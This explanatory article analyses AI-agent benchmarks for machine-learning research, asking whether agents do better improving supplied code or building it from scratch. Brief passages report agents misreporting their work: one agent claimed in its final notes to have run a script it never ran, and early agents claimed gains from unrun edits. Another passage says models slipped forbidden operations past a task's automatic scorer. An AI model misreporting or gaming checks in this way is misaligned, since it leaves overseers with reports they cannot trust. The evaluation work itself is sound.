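# Improving supplied code and building from scratch: how AI agents compare on machine-learning research tasks

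## What is being compared, and why the raw scores cannot be set side by side

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly writes and runs code, reads the output and decides what to do next. The program that gives the model its tools, prompts, memory and search procedure is called a scaffold. Since 2023, several research groups have built test suites that give agents machine-learning tasks, such as training a better image classifier, making a fine-tuning script run faster or reproducing the experiments of a published paper. In some suites the agent starts with a working program and must improve it, while in others it starts with only data, or only a paper, and must write all the code itself.

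The published scores for improving a program and for building one come from suites that differ in much more than the code they supply. The scores therefore cannot be compared directly, even though they seem to support the common view that agents are better at improving a program than at building one.

### One classifier, two starting points

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) gives the agent a script that trains a small neural network on these photographs and asks for better accuracy. In one run, the agent first ran the supplied script unchanged and recorded a test accuracy of 52.53% after five passes through the data. It then made three edits to the script. First it tripled the learning rate, which made the accuracy much worse. Next it added dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network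 during training, and got 49.34%. Finally it widened two layers of the network, reached 64.31%, saved its predictions and stopped.

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) collects 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. In the contest on telling dogs from cats, the agent gets a description of the task and a folder of images, but no program. To reach the point where the CIFAR-10 agent started, it has to work out how the files record the labels, hold some images back to check its own progress, choose a network, write the training code, keep within the machine's memory and write its predictions to a file with the right columns.

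Starter code is any code the agent receives at the outset, whether or not it runs. A working baseline is starter code that runs and already produces a result the grader can score. A supplied-code task begins from a working baseline, and a no-code task requires the agent to write the whole pipeline. Starter code and working baselines are easily confused. Chan and colleagues describe MLAgentBench as providing a simple baseline for each of its 13 tasks, but Huang and colleagues report that the starter code for four of them does not run by itself.

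Many suites also have a reference solution: a strong solution by the task's makers, normally hidden from the agent, which fixes the upper end of the score scale. *RSI-Forge* (2026) has a plain version of the arithmetic. If the starting solution scores *w*, the target scores *u* and the agent scores *v*, the normalized score is

$$b(v) = \frac{v - w}{u - w}$$

so that the starting solution lands on 0 and the target on 1. Suppose the makers of the CIFAR-10 task had a reference solution at 90% accuracy. The agent's climb from 52.53% to 64.31% would then be worth about 0.31. With a reference solution at 70% the same climb would be worth about 0.67.

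*OWE-Bench* (2026) normalizes scores in the same way and clips them to between 0 and 1, but the upper end of its scale varies by task. It is an exact answer on some tasks, an estimated engineering limit on others, and the best known result plus a margin on still others. *OWE-Bench* warns that such scores compare the remaining room for improvement only roughly. The same program can also serve as either end of the scale. In *Scientist World* (2026), evaluators can put a published paper's method in the agent's folder as a starting solution or withhold it.

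### The strong and the weak form of the claim

The strong form of the claim is that agents are specifically weak at building. If an improving task and a building task take a skilled person the same time and effort, the same agent will do worse at the building task. The weak form is only that building tasks are longer and harder, and that agents fail at long, hard tasks of every kind.

There is good independent evidence for half of the weak form. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, timed skilled people on most of them, and fitted each agent's chance of success with the formula

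$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The agent's time horizon is *h*. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the agent succeeds half the time. Success fell fairly regularly as human time increased.

In this notation, the weak form is that one *h* applies to both kinds of task, while the strong form is that an agent's *h* is shorter for building than for improving. The published fit can't be used to distinguish them because it assigns each agent a single *h* for all tasks. The strong form remains possible, since Kwa and colleagues note that tasks with the same human time vary widely in how hard they are for models.

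The weak form's other claim, that no-code tasks are longer, is less certain than it looks. It holds for *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether agents can replicate recent research papers from scratch. The researchers estimate that each replication would take an expert at least several days. Most of the models they tested stopped early, which they attribute to a weakness at long tasks, because the agents wrote sensible plans but did not carry them out. That diagnosis fits the weak form, but PaperBench has only no-code tasks, so it can't be checked there against tasks where agents improve supplied code.

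Building from scratch does not necessarily take longer than improving supplied code. Chan and colleagues estimate that for 22 of the 75 competitions in MLE-bench, where agents build from scratch, an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting the time to train models. RE-Bench, a suite of seven research-engineering tasks in which agents improve a starting solution, sets eight hours for each. The two figures are not fully comparable, because a sensible solution may fall well short of a medal.

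The natural way to separate the two forms is to give the same agent the same task with different amounts of supplied code. But taking code away makes the task longer for a person too, so scores should drop under either form. To support the strong form, the drop must be larger than the extra work would explain.

If only the weak form is true, the gap should shrink as time horizons grow, even without progress specific to building. If the strong form is true, forecasts based on code-improvement tasks will keep overstating what agents can build from scratch.

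### What a working baseline gives the agent

A working baseline gives an agent a valid submission from the start, meaning an output that the grader can score, whatever its quality. The agent can still submit the baseline if every change it tries fails. Producing a valid submission without a baseline is difficult. Chan and colleagues let their agents check a submission's validity as often as they liked, but all of the agents still often failed to produce a valid one, partly because they did not always use the checker.

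The supplied script also sets the data format, since it already reads the inputs and writes the output file. This prevents format errors only if the agent leaves those lines unchanged. Huang and colleagues found runs in which the agent changed its submission's format and the evaluator could not read it, even when the predictions were good.

The agent also has a score to beat, which gives it a numerical target instead of a general instruction to do well and lets it check after each experiment whether its score has changed. But it has to know whether higher or lower is better. While developing their suite, Huang and colleagues saw an agent working on a task about the progression of Parkinson's disease go from 61.40 to 76.16 and record an improvement, even though the score measured error and had therefore gotten worse.

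Finally, the code hints at a method. Anyone who opens the CIFAR-10 script learns that a convolutional network is a reasonable choice and sees training settings that at least run. How much this helps depends on which method the script's makers chose. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) starts its agents from established research repositories, with well-known baselines that leave headroom. The paper's reason is that agents given only raw data face "coding barriers", so a sound research idea can fail because of an engineering slip. Starace and colleagues bar agents from using the original authors' code because they want to measure the ability to write and run complex experiments from scratch. The two benchmarks therefore measure different things, which is a first reason for caution about comparing their results.

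Feedback complicates the comparison further, because benchmarks that supply code also tend to supply feedback. According to Starace and colleagues, RE-Bench lets the agent call a scoring function on most tasks and see exactly how well it is doing. The MLE-bench checker reports whether a file is valid but gives no score, and on PaperBench the agent never sees the marking scheme. If agents do better on RE-Bench, part of the benefit could come from the scoring function but be wrongly attributed to the starting solution.

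Suites that supply code usually subtract these advantages when scoring. The baseline ensures that an agent has something to submit, but an agent that submits the MLAgentBench baseline unchanged fails, and on a normalized scale the unchanged starting solution scores exactly 0.

### What it may cost

The agent may stay close to a poor design in the supplied code. In the CIFAR-10 run above, the agent changed the learning rate, added some dropout and widened the layers, all adjustments to the network already in the file. Without that code, an agent might have started with a stronger, well-known architecture, or it might have produced something worse or nothing at all. To show that the supplied code held the agent back, we would need to compare this run with one on the same task without the code.

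There is better evidence that the quality of the supplied code matters. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) compared coding agents building on human-written changes with agents building on agent-written ones. The agents mostly did worse on agent-written code, with success rates lower by up to 13.1%. So working baselines can differ in how much they help. The result also blurs the line between the two kinds of task, because an agent that starts from an empty folder is improving agent-written code once its first version runs.

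Reading code also takes up space in a model's context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take in at once. One of the scaffolds that Chan and colleagues tested often filled the window by opening files thousands of lines long. A large research repository gives an agent more chances to do this than a single short script does.

### Four suites with four different bars

The table sets out the designs of the four suites that come up most often in this argument.

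| Suite | Code supplied | What counts as success | Time limit | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAgentBench | Working baseline on most tasks; on four, code that does not run by itself | A result at least 10% better than the baseline | 5 hours and 50 actions (30 for GPT-4) | None; the yardstick is the baseline |
| RE-Bench | A starting solution to improve | No single bar: a score from 0 (starting solution) to 1 (reference solution) | 8 hours' work per task | Skilled professionals, in runs of 7–9 hours |
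| MLE-bench | None | A Kaggle medal, bronze or better | 24 hours | The contest's own leaderboard |
| PaperBench | None; the authors' code is off limits | No single bar: the weighted share of rubric requirements met | 12 hours in the main test | Machine-learning PhDs, on four papers |

The best agent on MLAgentBench had an average success rate of 37.5%. In MLE-bench's original tests, the best agent earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of attempts. The difference between these figures alone doesn't show how much harder it is for agents to build from scratch than to improve supplied code.

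The different thresholds for success are enough to make the raw scores incomparable. Success on MLAgentBench means beating the baseline by 10%, so its difficulty depends on how weak the supplied program is. With a baseline accuracy of 52.53%, an agent needs about 57.8%. With a baseline of 95%, it would need 104.5%, which is impossible. The threshold for a bronze medal depends on the human competition. It is the top 10% in a contest with a thousand teams or more, and the top 40% in one with fewer than 250.

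PaperBench's replication score is another kind of quantity, a measure of partial credit. Its rubric is a tree of requirements. A judge passes or fails each of the smallest ones, and weighted averages up the tree combine the results into a single score. The best average in the main test was 21.0%, which an agent could reach without fully replicating any paper.

The scoring rule alone can greatly change an agent's result, as benchmarks that test agents on speeding up existing software show. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares two of them. GSO gives credit only if the agent's patch is at least as fast as an official reference patch, whereas SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup by the reference patch's speedup. If the reference patch makes a program four times faster and the agent's patch makes it three times faster, the agent's patch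 fails on GSO but scores 0.75 on SWE-fficiency.

The models and scaffolds differ too. The 37.5% comes from Claude 3 Opus in the scaffold that Huang and colleagues wrote for MLAgentBench. The 16.9% comes from o1-preview, a different company's model, in AIDE, a scaffold designed for Kaggle contests. Chan and colleagues also tried a lightly modified version of the MLAgentBench scaffold on their competitions. GPT-4o won medals in 0.8% of attempts with this scaffold, compared with 8.7% in AIDE. Changing the scaffold while keeping the model and tasks fixed therefore changed the result about tenfold, whereas the two headline figures differ by a little more than a factor of two.

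The headline figures also go out of date. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports a medal rate of 43.56% on the same 75 competitions, as measured by its developers. This is higher than the 37.5%, but concluding from those two figures that agents build better than they improve would be no sounder than the original inference.

Putting both kinds of work into one suite does not by itself make their raw scores comparable. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked the same coding agents to create a complete new agent in an empty workspace, add features to an existing codebase, and optimize a working agent towards a measurable target. The products were software agents, so the evidence on machine-learning work is indirect. The best averages were 19.1 out of 100 for creation and 31.6 for adding features. In the optimization tasks, even the best model covered, on average, no more than 5% of the distance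 between the starting agent and the target, and 12 of the 25 runs failed to beat the starting agent.

The scores of 19.1, 31.6 and 5% cannot be ranked, even with the same models, because the tasks and the scoring methods differ. The creation and editing scores are partial credit against rubrics, with a different AI judge for each. The optimization figure is the share of the distance to a perfect 100 that the agent closes, so an agent that raises a starting program's score from 60 to 62 has closed 5%. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that improving a working program is the hardest of the three tasks.

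## MLAgentBench: one suite that contains both kinds of task

MLAgentBench avoids some of the problems that make AgentSWE's three scores impossible to rank. It runs the same agents on every task and applies the same 10% rule for success. Some tasks come with a working baseline and others don't, so the published results allow a rough comparison between improving supplied code and building from scratch.

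The suite is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of ability. Huang, Vora and colleagues presented the first version in *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* in October 2023, and Huang and colleagues published the final paper at a machine-learning conference in 2024. The best-performing model they tested, Claude 3 Opus, dates from February 2024.

### Thirteen tasks and one scaffold

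The 13 tasks fall into five categories. The canonical tasks use well-studied datasets: CIFAR-10, imdb (classifying film reviews as positive or negative), and ogbn-arxiv (classifying scientific papers by subject using their citation links). The classic tasks are two introductory Kaggle contests. The third category contains four more Kaggle contests, which opened between August 2022 and May 2023, recently enough that they might not be in the models' training data. The last two categories are problems from current research and programs that the agent must make faster.

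The four tasks without a working baseline are imdb, house-price, spaceship-titanic and fathomnet. The evaluator compares the agent's score on these with that of a trivial prediction, such as 50% accuracy on imdb. These tasks are close to tasks with no supplied code, although the agent gets an unfinished script.

Huang and colleagues ran each agent eight times on each task. The table gives their results for Claude 3 Opus. The last column averages only the runs that ended with a valid submission, and a positive figure always means a better result.

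| Category | Task | Working baseline? | Success rate | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | CIFAR-10 | Yes | 62.5% | 18.5% |
| Canonical | imdb | No | 25.0% | 82.0% |
| Canonical | ogbn-arxiv | Yes | 87.5% | 49.5% |
| Classic Kaggle | house-price | No | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Classic Kaggle | spaceship-titanic | No | 100.0% | 44.8% |
| Recent Kaggle | parkinsons-disease | Yes | 0.0% | −0.1% |
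| Recent Kaggle | fathomnet | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Recent Kaggle | feedback (scoring essays) | Yes | 87.5% | 74.5% |
| Recent Kaggle | identify-contrails | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Recent research | CLRS (imitating classic algorithms) | Yes | 25.0% | −11.6% |
| Recent research | BabyLM (training a small language model) | Yes | 0.0% | −0.5% |
| Code speed | llama-inference | Yes | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Code speed | vectorization | Yes | 0.0% | −18.7% |

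The scaffold written for the suite is usually called MLAB. At each step it prompts the model for a reflection on the last result, an updated research plan, a check on which claims in the plan experiments have confirmed, a thought, and then an action. The prompt contains only the three most recent steps, so the model copies the plan forward each time as a longer memory.

Huang and colleagues added the fact check because early agents often reported an improvement after editing a script they had never run. The check did not fully solve the problem. One agent recorded a 10% improvement after getting an accuracy of 26.35%, even though the baseline of 51.80% was written a few lines above.

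Parts of MLAB seem better suited to editing code than to writing it from scratch. The agent is instructed to measure the baseline, where there is one, before trying to improve on it. The suite has an action that writes text directly to a file, but it isn't listed in the one prompt that Huang and colleagues print in full, which is from a CIFAR-10 run. An agent with that prompt has to create a new program by describing it to a second language-model call, through a tool meant mainly for editing existing scripts. If the prompts for the no-code tasks listed the same tools, the scaffold made building from scratch harder.

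### Agents did better without a baseline, on average

On MLAgentBench, Claude 3 Opus succeeded in 56% of its runs on the four tasks without a working baseline and in 29% on the nine tasks with one. This is the opposite of the usual claim that agents do better when given working code. Huang and colleagues do not report this split, which is calculated here from their published success rates for each task.

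Five of the seven models show the same order. GPT-4 reverses it, with 12.5% and 22%, and Mixtral almost never succeeds. The next table gives the averages for all seven, followed by the same comparison within the two categories that contain both kinds of task. All figures are percentages of runs.

| Model | All: no baseline (4 tasks) | All: baseline (9) | Canonical: no baseline (1) | Canonical: baseline (2) | Recent Kaggle: no baseline (1) | Recent Kaggle: baseline (3) |
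|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.3 | 29.2 | 25.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 29.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 46.9 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 2.1 | 40.6 | 19.4 | 0.0 | 43.8 | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 37.5 | 20.8 | 12.5 | 43.8 | 0.0 | 33.3 |
| Claude 1.0 | 21.9 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4 | 12.5 | 22.2 | 25.0 | 56.3 | 0.0 | 12.5 |
| Mixtral | 3.1 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

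Within each category, the order reverses. Claude 3 Opus succeeded in 75% of runs with a baseline and 25% without on the canonical tasks, and in 29% and 0% on the recent Kaggle contests. No model did better without a baseline in either category, though Gemini Pro and Mixtral scored 0% both with and without one on the recent contests.

A pattern that holds inside each group of a dataset can reverse when the groups are pooled. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and it arises when the things under comparison are spread unevenly over easy and hard groups. Each overall average is a weighted sum of category averages, and the weights differ between the two kinds of task. For Claude 3 Opus, the tasks without a baseline give

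$$\tfrac{1}{4}(25) + \tfrac{2}{4}(100) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0) = 56.25$$

where the terms stand for the canonical, classic Kaggle and recent Kaggle tasks. The tasks with a baseline give

$$\tfrac{2}{9}(75) + \tfrac{3}{9}(29.2) + \tfrac{2}{9}(12.5) + \tfrac{2}{9}(0) \approx 29.2$$

for the canonical, recent Kaggle, research and code-speed tasks. Half the weight in the first sum falls on two introductory contests, which Claude 3 Opus passed every time. Neither of those contests appears in the second sum, while four of its nine tasks come from two categories in which the model almost always failed.

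In the textbook form of the paradox, every group contains both kinds of item. Here three of the five categories contain only one kind, so it is safer to say that the overall averages compare different mixtures of tasks. If we pool only the tasks in the two mixed categories, Claude 3 Opus scores 47.5% with a baseline and 12.5% without one. The other six models also score higher with a baseline.

The two introductory contests may be easy for reasons that have little to do with skill at building. The house-price contest has been on Kaggle since 2016, and a model trained on many solutions to it may not need a supplied script, because it can more or less reproduce one. Huang and colleagues contrast the high success on older datasets with the failures on contests that may postdate the models' training.

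GPT-4 is an exception because it mostly failed on the introductory contests too, passing each once in eight runs. Its lower limit on actions may also have hurt it more on tasks where it had to write everything, but the results don't show whether it did.

### How runs without a baseline fail

Huang and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause only for CIFAR-10, which comes with baseline code. They found, for example, that in 40% of the Claude 1.0 runs the agent planned too complex an edit and got stuck debugging it. For the tasks without supplied code, we have to infer the causes of failure from the success rates and average improvements.

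On imdb, Claude 3 Opus succeeded in two of its eight runs, and its valid submissions beat the trivial prediction by 82% on average. The other six runs can't have produced valid submissions. Since the trivial accuracy is 50%, an improvement can't exceed 100%. If a third run had produced a valid submission but fallen short of the 10% improvement required for success, the average would be at most (100 + 100 + 10) / 3 = 70%, below the reported 82%.

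The same reasoning gives two valid runs for GPT-4 on imdb and one for GPT-4-turbo. The other four models have an average improvement of exactly zero on this task, which is consistent with their having no valid submissions. Agents that finished did well, since an 82% improvement on 50% is an accuracy of 91%, far above the 55% needed to succeed. The task description also told the agent which method to use, fine-tuning a pretrained language model called BERT. So the other runs failed because the agents never ran a complete program to the end, not because they lacked a good idea or narrowly missed a demanding threshold.

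House-price shows the same pattern. Every model's valid submissions improved on the trivial prediction by 100.0% on average. The contest is scored by error, which cannot fall by more than 100%, so if the percentage measures the reduction in error, every valid run must have met the success threshold. In that case, the success rate on this task is the share of runs that ended with a valid file. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro produced one in all eight runs, and GPT-4 and Mixtral each produced one in only one of eight.

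When the agent starts from a working baseline, many failures are valid results that are no better than the original, or are worse. Across seven models and the nine tasks with a baseline, 24 of the 63 average improvements are clearly negative, compared with none of the 28 on the four no-code tasks. Part of that difference arises because improvement on the no-code tasks is measured against a trivial prediction, and a trained model can hardly do worse than that.

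An agent can fail to produce a valid submission even when it starts with a script that already produces one. On the feedback task, GPT-4's valid submissions cut the error by 78% on average, but it succeeded in only one of eight runs. By the argument used for imdb, that was the only run that ended with a valid submission.

The CIFAR-10 run described earlier was luckier. After its last experiment, the agent rewrote the lines of the script that save the predictions, then submitted its answer without running the new version. It wrote in its final notes that it had run it. The predictions must have come from the supplied lines, which had saved them to a file at the end of that experiment.

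### How much the comparison can bear

The comparison inside categories rests on two no-code tasks, imdb and fathomnet, with eight runs per model on each. If a model succeeds in two of eight runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 3% to 65%. Pooling all seven models helps a little, giving 5 successes in 56 runs on imdb against 45 in 112 on the two canonical tasks with a baseline. But repeating imdb with more models can't show whether a different no-code task would have been as hard. Huang and colleagues did not time people on any of the tasks, so we can't tell whether imdb takes more work than CIFAR-10 or is harder for agents despite taking the same amount of work. The comparison therefore can't separate the strong form of the claim from the weak one.

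The supplied baselines also vary. Huang and colleagues mention, without naming the tasks, that some of the scripts write only dummy predictions. Such a script gives the agent the right file format and a valid submission, but no model to improve. The feedback task may be one of these, since cutting error by about 75% is hard against a sensible baseline. Counting it as a no-code task would reverse the recent Kaggle comparison for Claude 3 Opus, to 0% with a baseline and 44% without. The canonical comparison would still hold, and it is the better evidence.

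The success rate means little on two tasks with a baseline, identify-contrails and CLRS, because the unedited script's submission counted as a success 40% and 43% of the time, respectively. In MLAgentBench's code repository, the baseline policy runs the supplied script and submits the result, and the evaluator compares each run with the average of the baseline runs. If training varies enough from run to run, an unchanged script will sometimes beat its own average by more than 10%, which may explain these successes.

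Claude 3 Opus did worse than the unedited script on both of these tasks, and GPT-4 and Claude 1.0 achieved 50% on CLRS, which is hardly better than leaving the script unchanged. Even when identify-contrails is left out of the recent Kaggle contests, no model does better at building from scratch than at improving supplied code.

The 10% rule itself becomes awkward when there is no real baseline. The published caption to the table of average improvements still includes what looks like a drafting query about how to compute an improvement on such tasks, since any gain over zero is infinite in percentage terms. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MLToolBench*, later repaired the rule. Dividing by the baseline fails when the baseline is zero, and it reverses the direction of improvement when the baseline is negative. They therefore count a run as a success if

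$$s\,(m - b) > \max(0.10\,|b|,\ 0.01)$$

Here *m* is the agent's result, *b* is the baseline, and *s* is +1 if higher scores are better and −1 if lower ones are. With a baseline of 0, a result of 0.005 fails and one of 0.02 succeeds.

### Changing the scaffold

Huang and colleagues also ran GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus in two general-purpose scaffolds, AutoGPT and a simple agent from the LangChain software library. GPT-4-turbo's success rate over all 13 tasks was 26.0% in MLAB, 2.9% in AutoGPT and 1.0% in LangChain. Claude 3 Opus's rates, in the same order, were 37.5%, 13.5% and 33.7%. LangChain nearly matched MLAB with Claude partly because it is simpler, which made the agent less likely to get the format of its submission wrong.

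The overall difference in success rate between tasks with and without supplied code depends heavily on the scaffold. With AutoGPT, Claude 3 Opus succeeded in 41% of its runs on the four no-code tasks and 1% on the nine with a baseline (again calculated from the published rates). All but one of these successes came from the two introductory contests. With LangChain, the success rates were 50% and 26%, close to those with MLAB.

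Within the canonical category, the order is more consistent across agents. Claude 3 Opus scored 75% with a baseline and 25% without in both LangChain and MLAB, and 6% and 0% in AutoGPT. So the advantage of a baseline there is not unique to MLAB, even if some of MLAB's tools favor editing. It still depends on imdb, the only canonical task without a baseline.

### Later models

In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) later ran three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, in MLAB on three of the original tasks, to compare them with a small model they had trained. GPT-5 improved on the initial script by 61% on CIFAR-10, 12% on house-price and 13% on feedback, averaged over eight runs. The paper gives limits of 15 steps and 30 minutes for collecting training data and used the same settings for testing, so these runs seem to have been much shorter than the original ones.

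These figures can't update the split, because Liu and colleagues measure every gain against an initial script, even on house-price. They do show how much the choice of baseline matters. Gemini Pro succeeded in all eight of its house-price runs in the original test, where it had to beat a trivial prediction. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much later model, improved on the initial script by only 1.2% on average, which would count as a failure under the 10% rule. The gain on feedback also fell, from 74.5% for Claude 3 Opus in the original test to 13% for GPT-5 in the later one, so the two tests almost certainly used different starting scripts.

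Yu and colleagues report more recent results with the same scaffold but new tasks. They ran Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 with MLAgentBench's standard tools on 25 synthetic tasks, ten times each, with a limit of 50 steps or one hour. Under the repaired 10% rule, Gemini succeeded in 65.2% of runs and Claude in 64.8%. On ten further tasks with different data sources or prediction targets, Gemini reached 52% and Claude 45%. Adding tools for inspecting data and checking code slightly lowered both models' success rates on both sets of tasks.

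Models from 2026 can therefore improve a supplied baseline by 10% in about half to two-thirds of their runs on tasks of this kind. But all 35 tasks come with a baseline, so the results don't measure how the same models would do without one.

An undated adaptation of the suite, *harbor-datasets-mlab* by the developer danil-e, could help with that. It repackages nine of the original tasks for current agents. Each package contains the data, instructions and a scorer, but the description mentions no starter code. Five of the nine tasks, including CIFAR-10 and ogbn-arxiv, had a working baseline in the original suite. If the packages do omit starter code, running the same agent on both versions of those five tasks would compare improving supplied code with building from scratch on the same task. danil-e reports no results.

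## RE-Bench and Anthropic's training-speed task: improving a working solution against the clock

MLAgentBench has no results for people, so its scores can't show whether an agent improves a program better than an engineer would. RE-Bench, a suite of seven tasks from the research organization METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), includes results from skilled professionals, who worked for up to eight hours on a task and were told to get the best score they could.

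### Seven tasks and what they start from

Some RE-Bench starting solutions seem to save the agent much more work than others, judging by Kwa and colleagues' one-sentence descriptions of the tasks. The last column of the table is a judgment based on those descriptions.

| Task | What the agent has to do | What the score depends on | How much the start supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing its behavior | Log of the running time | A complete working script |
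| Fix Embedding | Restore a language model whose embeddings (the numbers that represent words) are in the wrong order | log(loss − 1.5) | A damaged model; the agent devises the repair |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn a small language model into a chatbot | Share of comparisons won against two other models | A trained model; the method is open |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Use small training runs to predict the best settings for a much larger one | Loss at the chosen settings, plus the error in the predicted loss | A research question more than a program |
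| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Write prompts and a scaffold so that GPT-3.5 can solve programming problems | Share of 175 unseen problems solved | Probably thin |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write a small program for a graphics processor that computes running totals | Log of the running time | Probably thin |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a text-prediction model without operations such as division | log(loss − 1.5) | Probably thin |

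Optimize LLM Foundry is the clearest case of improving supplied code. In the kernel and restricted-architecture tasks, the agent has to write the central part itself, and the starting solution may do little more than show the expected format and set the zero point of the score. So RE-Bench partly tests the writing of new code, although the agent always starts with supplied files.

### Scoring on a log scale

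RE-Bench uses the normalized score introduced earlier, with the starting solution at 0 and the reference solution at 1. On the two speed tasks, the quantity that goes into the formula is the logarithm of the running time. Take an invented example in which the starting program needs 400 seconds, the reference solution needs 100, and the agent gets the time down to 200. The agent's score is

$$\frac{\log 400 - \log 200}{\log 400 - \log 100} = \frac{\log 2}{\log 4} = 0.5$$

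If the score were based on plain seconds, the agent would have closed 200 of the 300 seconds between the two programs and scored 0.67. On the log scale, each halving of the running time adds the same amount to the score, here 0.5. An agent that reached 50 seconds would score 1.5 on the log scale and 1.17 in plain seconds. A score in plain seconds could never exceed 1.33, because the running time can't fall below zero, while the log scale has no upper limit.

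The tasks scored by log(loss − 1.5) work similarly. Loss measures how badly a language model predicts text. Cutting it from 3.5 to 2.5 counts as much as cutting it from 2.5 to 2.0, because each step halves the distance to 1.5.

How far a model appears to outperform a human can depend on the scale used. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model cut the running time of the fine-tuning script in Optimize LLM Foundry from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. The card describes this as double the human score, which matches the ratio of the two running times. But if 300 seconds is the zero point, the model's score is about 1.6 times the human's under the log formula and about 1.2 times when measured by seconds saved.

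### Scores for models of 2025 and 2026

METR also turns the scores into passes and failures. Kwa and colleagues count a run as a success if it reaches the average score of human runs lasting seven to nine hours. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives success rates on this measure, taken from METR's released run logs. The table shows eight of the models listed on that page.

| Model | Success rate |
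|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

The bar is an average of human scores, so a professional with eight hours would clear it only about half the time if those scores are spread evenly around it. A 62% success rate is therefore slightly better than a typical professional's. The bar may also be a little high, since Kwa and colleagues let the professionals use AI tools on these tasks.

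Small differences in the table mean little. The unrounded figure for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.9744, is what 38 successes in 39 runs would give, or five or six runs per task. If that count is right and the runs cover all seven tasks, the model failed at most once on the kernel and restricted-architecture tasks, where it had to write much of the code. That is some evidence against a special weakness at building, but even on these tasks the agent starts with something it can submit. On the restricted-architecture task, Kwa and colleagues found that models sometimes used forbidden operations indirectly, in ways that the automatic scorer missed, although they judged the effect on their results to be negligible.

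With success rates this close to 100%, RE-Bench's pass/fail results can barely distinguish Claude Opus 4.6 from stronger models, but the normalized scores can still rise. Google DeepMind reports averages of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, which lets the model reason for longer. Both averages are higher than the reference solutions' scores.

Scores have no upper limit, so one very good result can raise the average considerably. If 1.27 is the equally weighted average of five tasks, and the model scored 2 on Optimize LLM Foundry, it averaged about 1.09 on the other four. That would still beat the reference solutions, but by much less than 1.27 does. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists several newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon, so 1.27 may not be the company's current best.

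### One long run or sixteen short ones

Gemini 3 Pro matches the average professional in only 35% of METR's runs, but it scores slightly above the reference solutions on Google's measure. This may be partly because the reference solutions and the average human result are different baselines. How Google uses the time also explains part of the difference.

In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the agent gets 16 two-hour attempts at each task, 32 hours in total, and only the best attempt counts. The researchers ran 24 attempts per task and repeatedly drew random samples of 16 to estimate the best score. For the Scaling Law Experiment, they used the average score instead, because the agent can't see its score and so can't pick out its best attempt. They left out the chatbot and Rust tasks, which need internet access.

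Keeping the best of many attempts can turn a low success rate into a high one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With *p* at 35%, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 99.9%. Even at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 3%, it is about 40%. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that misunderstands a task is likely to misunderstand it again. METR's success rates also may not hold for two-hour attempts. Still, the formula shows why a best-of-16 score can't be compared with a single human run.

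A fairer comparison would give people 32 hours as well. Suppose four professionals each spend eight hours on a task and submit only their best result. If each has an even chance of reaching the human average, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them will. An agent making 16 two-hour attempts has the same 94% chance if each attempt has a 16% chance of reaching that average. An agent can therefore lose most one-to-one contests with a professional and still match professionals when both sides have 32 hours to divide as they choose.

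Short attempts also limit the time lost when an agent gives up or gets stuck. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed runs by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, on their full set of tasks, and attributed half of the failures to abandoning the task too early. An agent that quits 20 minutes into an eight-hour run wastes most of its allotted time, but if it quits 20 minutes into a two-hour attempt, it still has 15 attempts left. A person loses more by starting over because much of what they learn in the first hours helps them later.

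How an agent compares with a person depends on how well the person knows the code. Kwa and colleagues gave real problems from one of METR's code repositories to its maintainers and to outside contractors, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The professionals on RE-Bench, like the contractors, were new to the code. An engineer improving their own program might get much further in eight hours, so matching RE-Bench's human average doesn't mean matching a program's own developers.

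### Why working code rewards speed

Agents and people who are given a working program can run experiments almost at once. They change something, run the program, compare the score and keep the better version. Because a failed experiment wastes only the time spent on it, making many mediocre attempts can produce a better result than making a few good ones.

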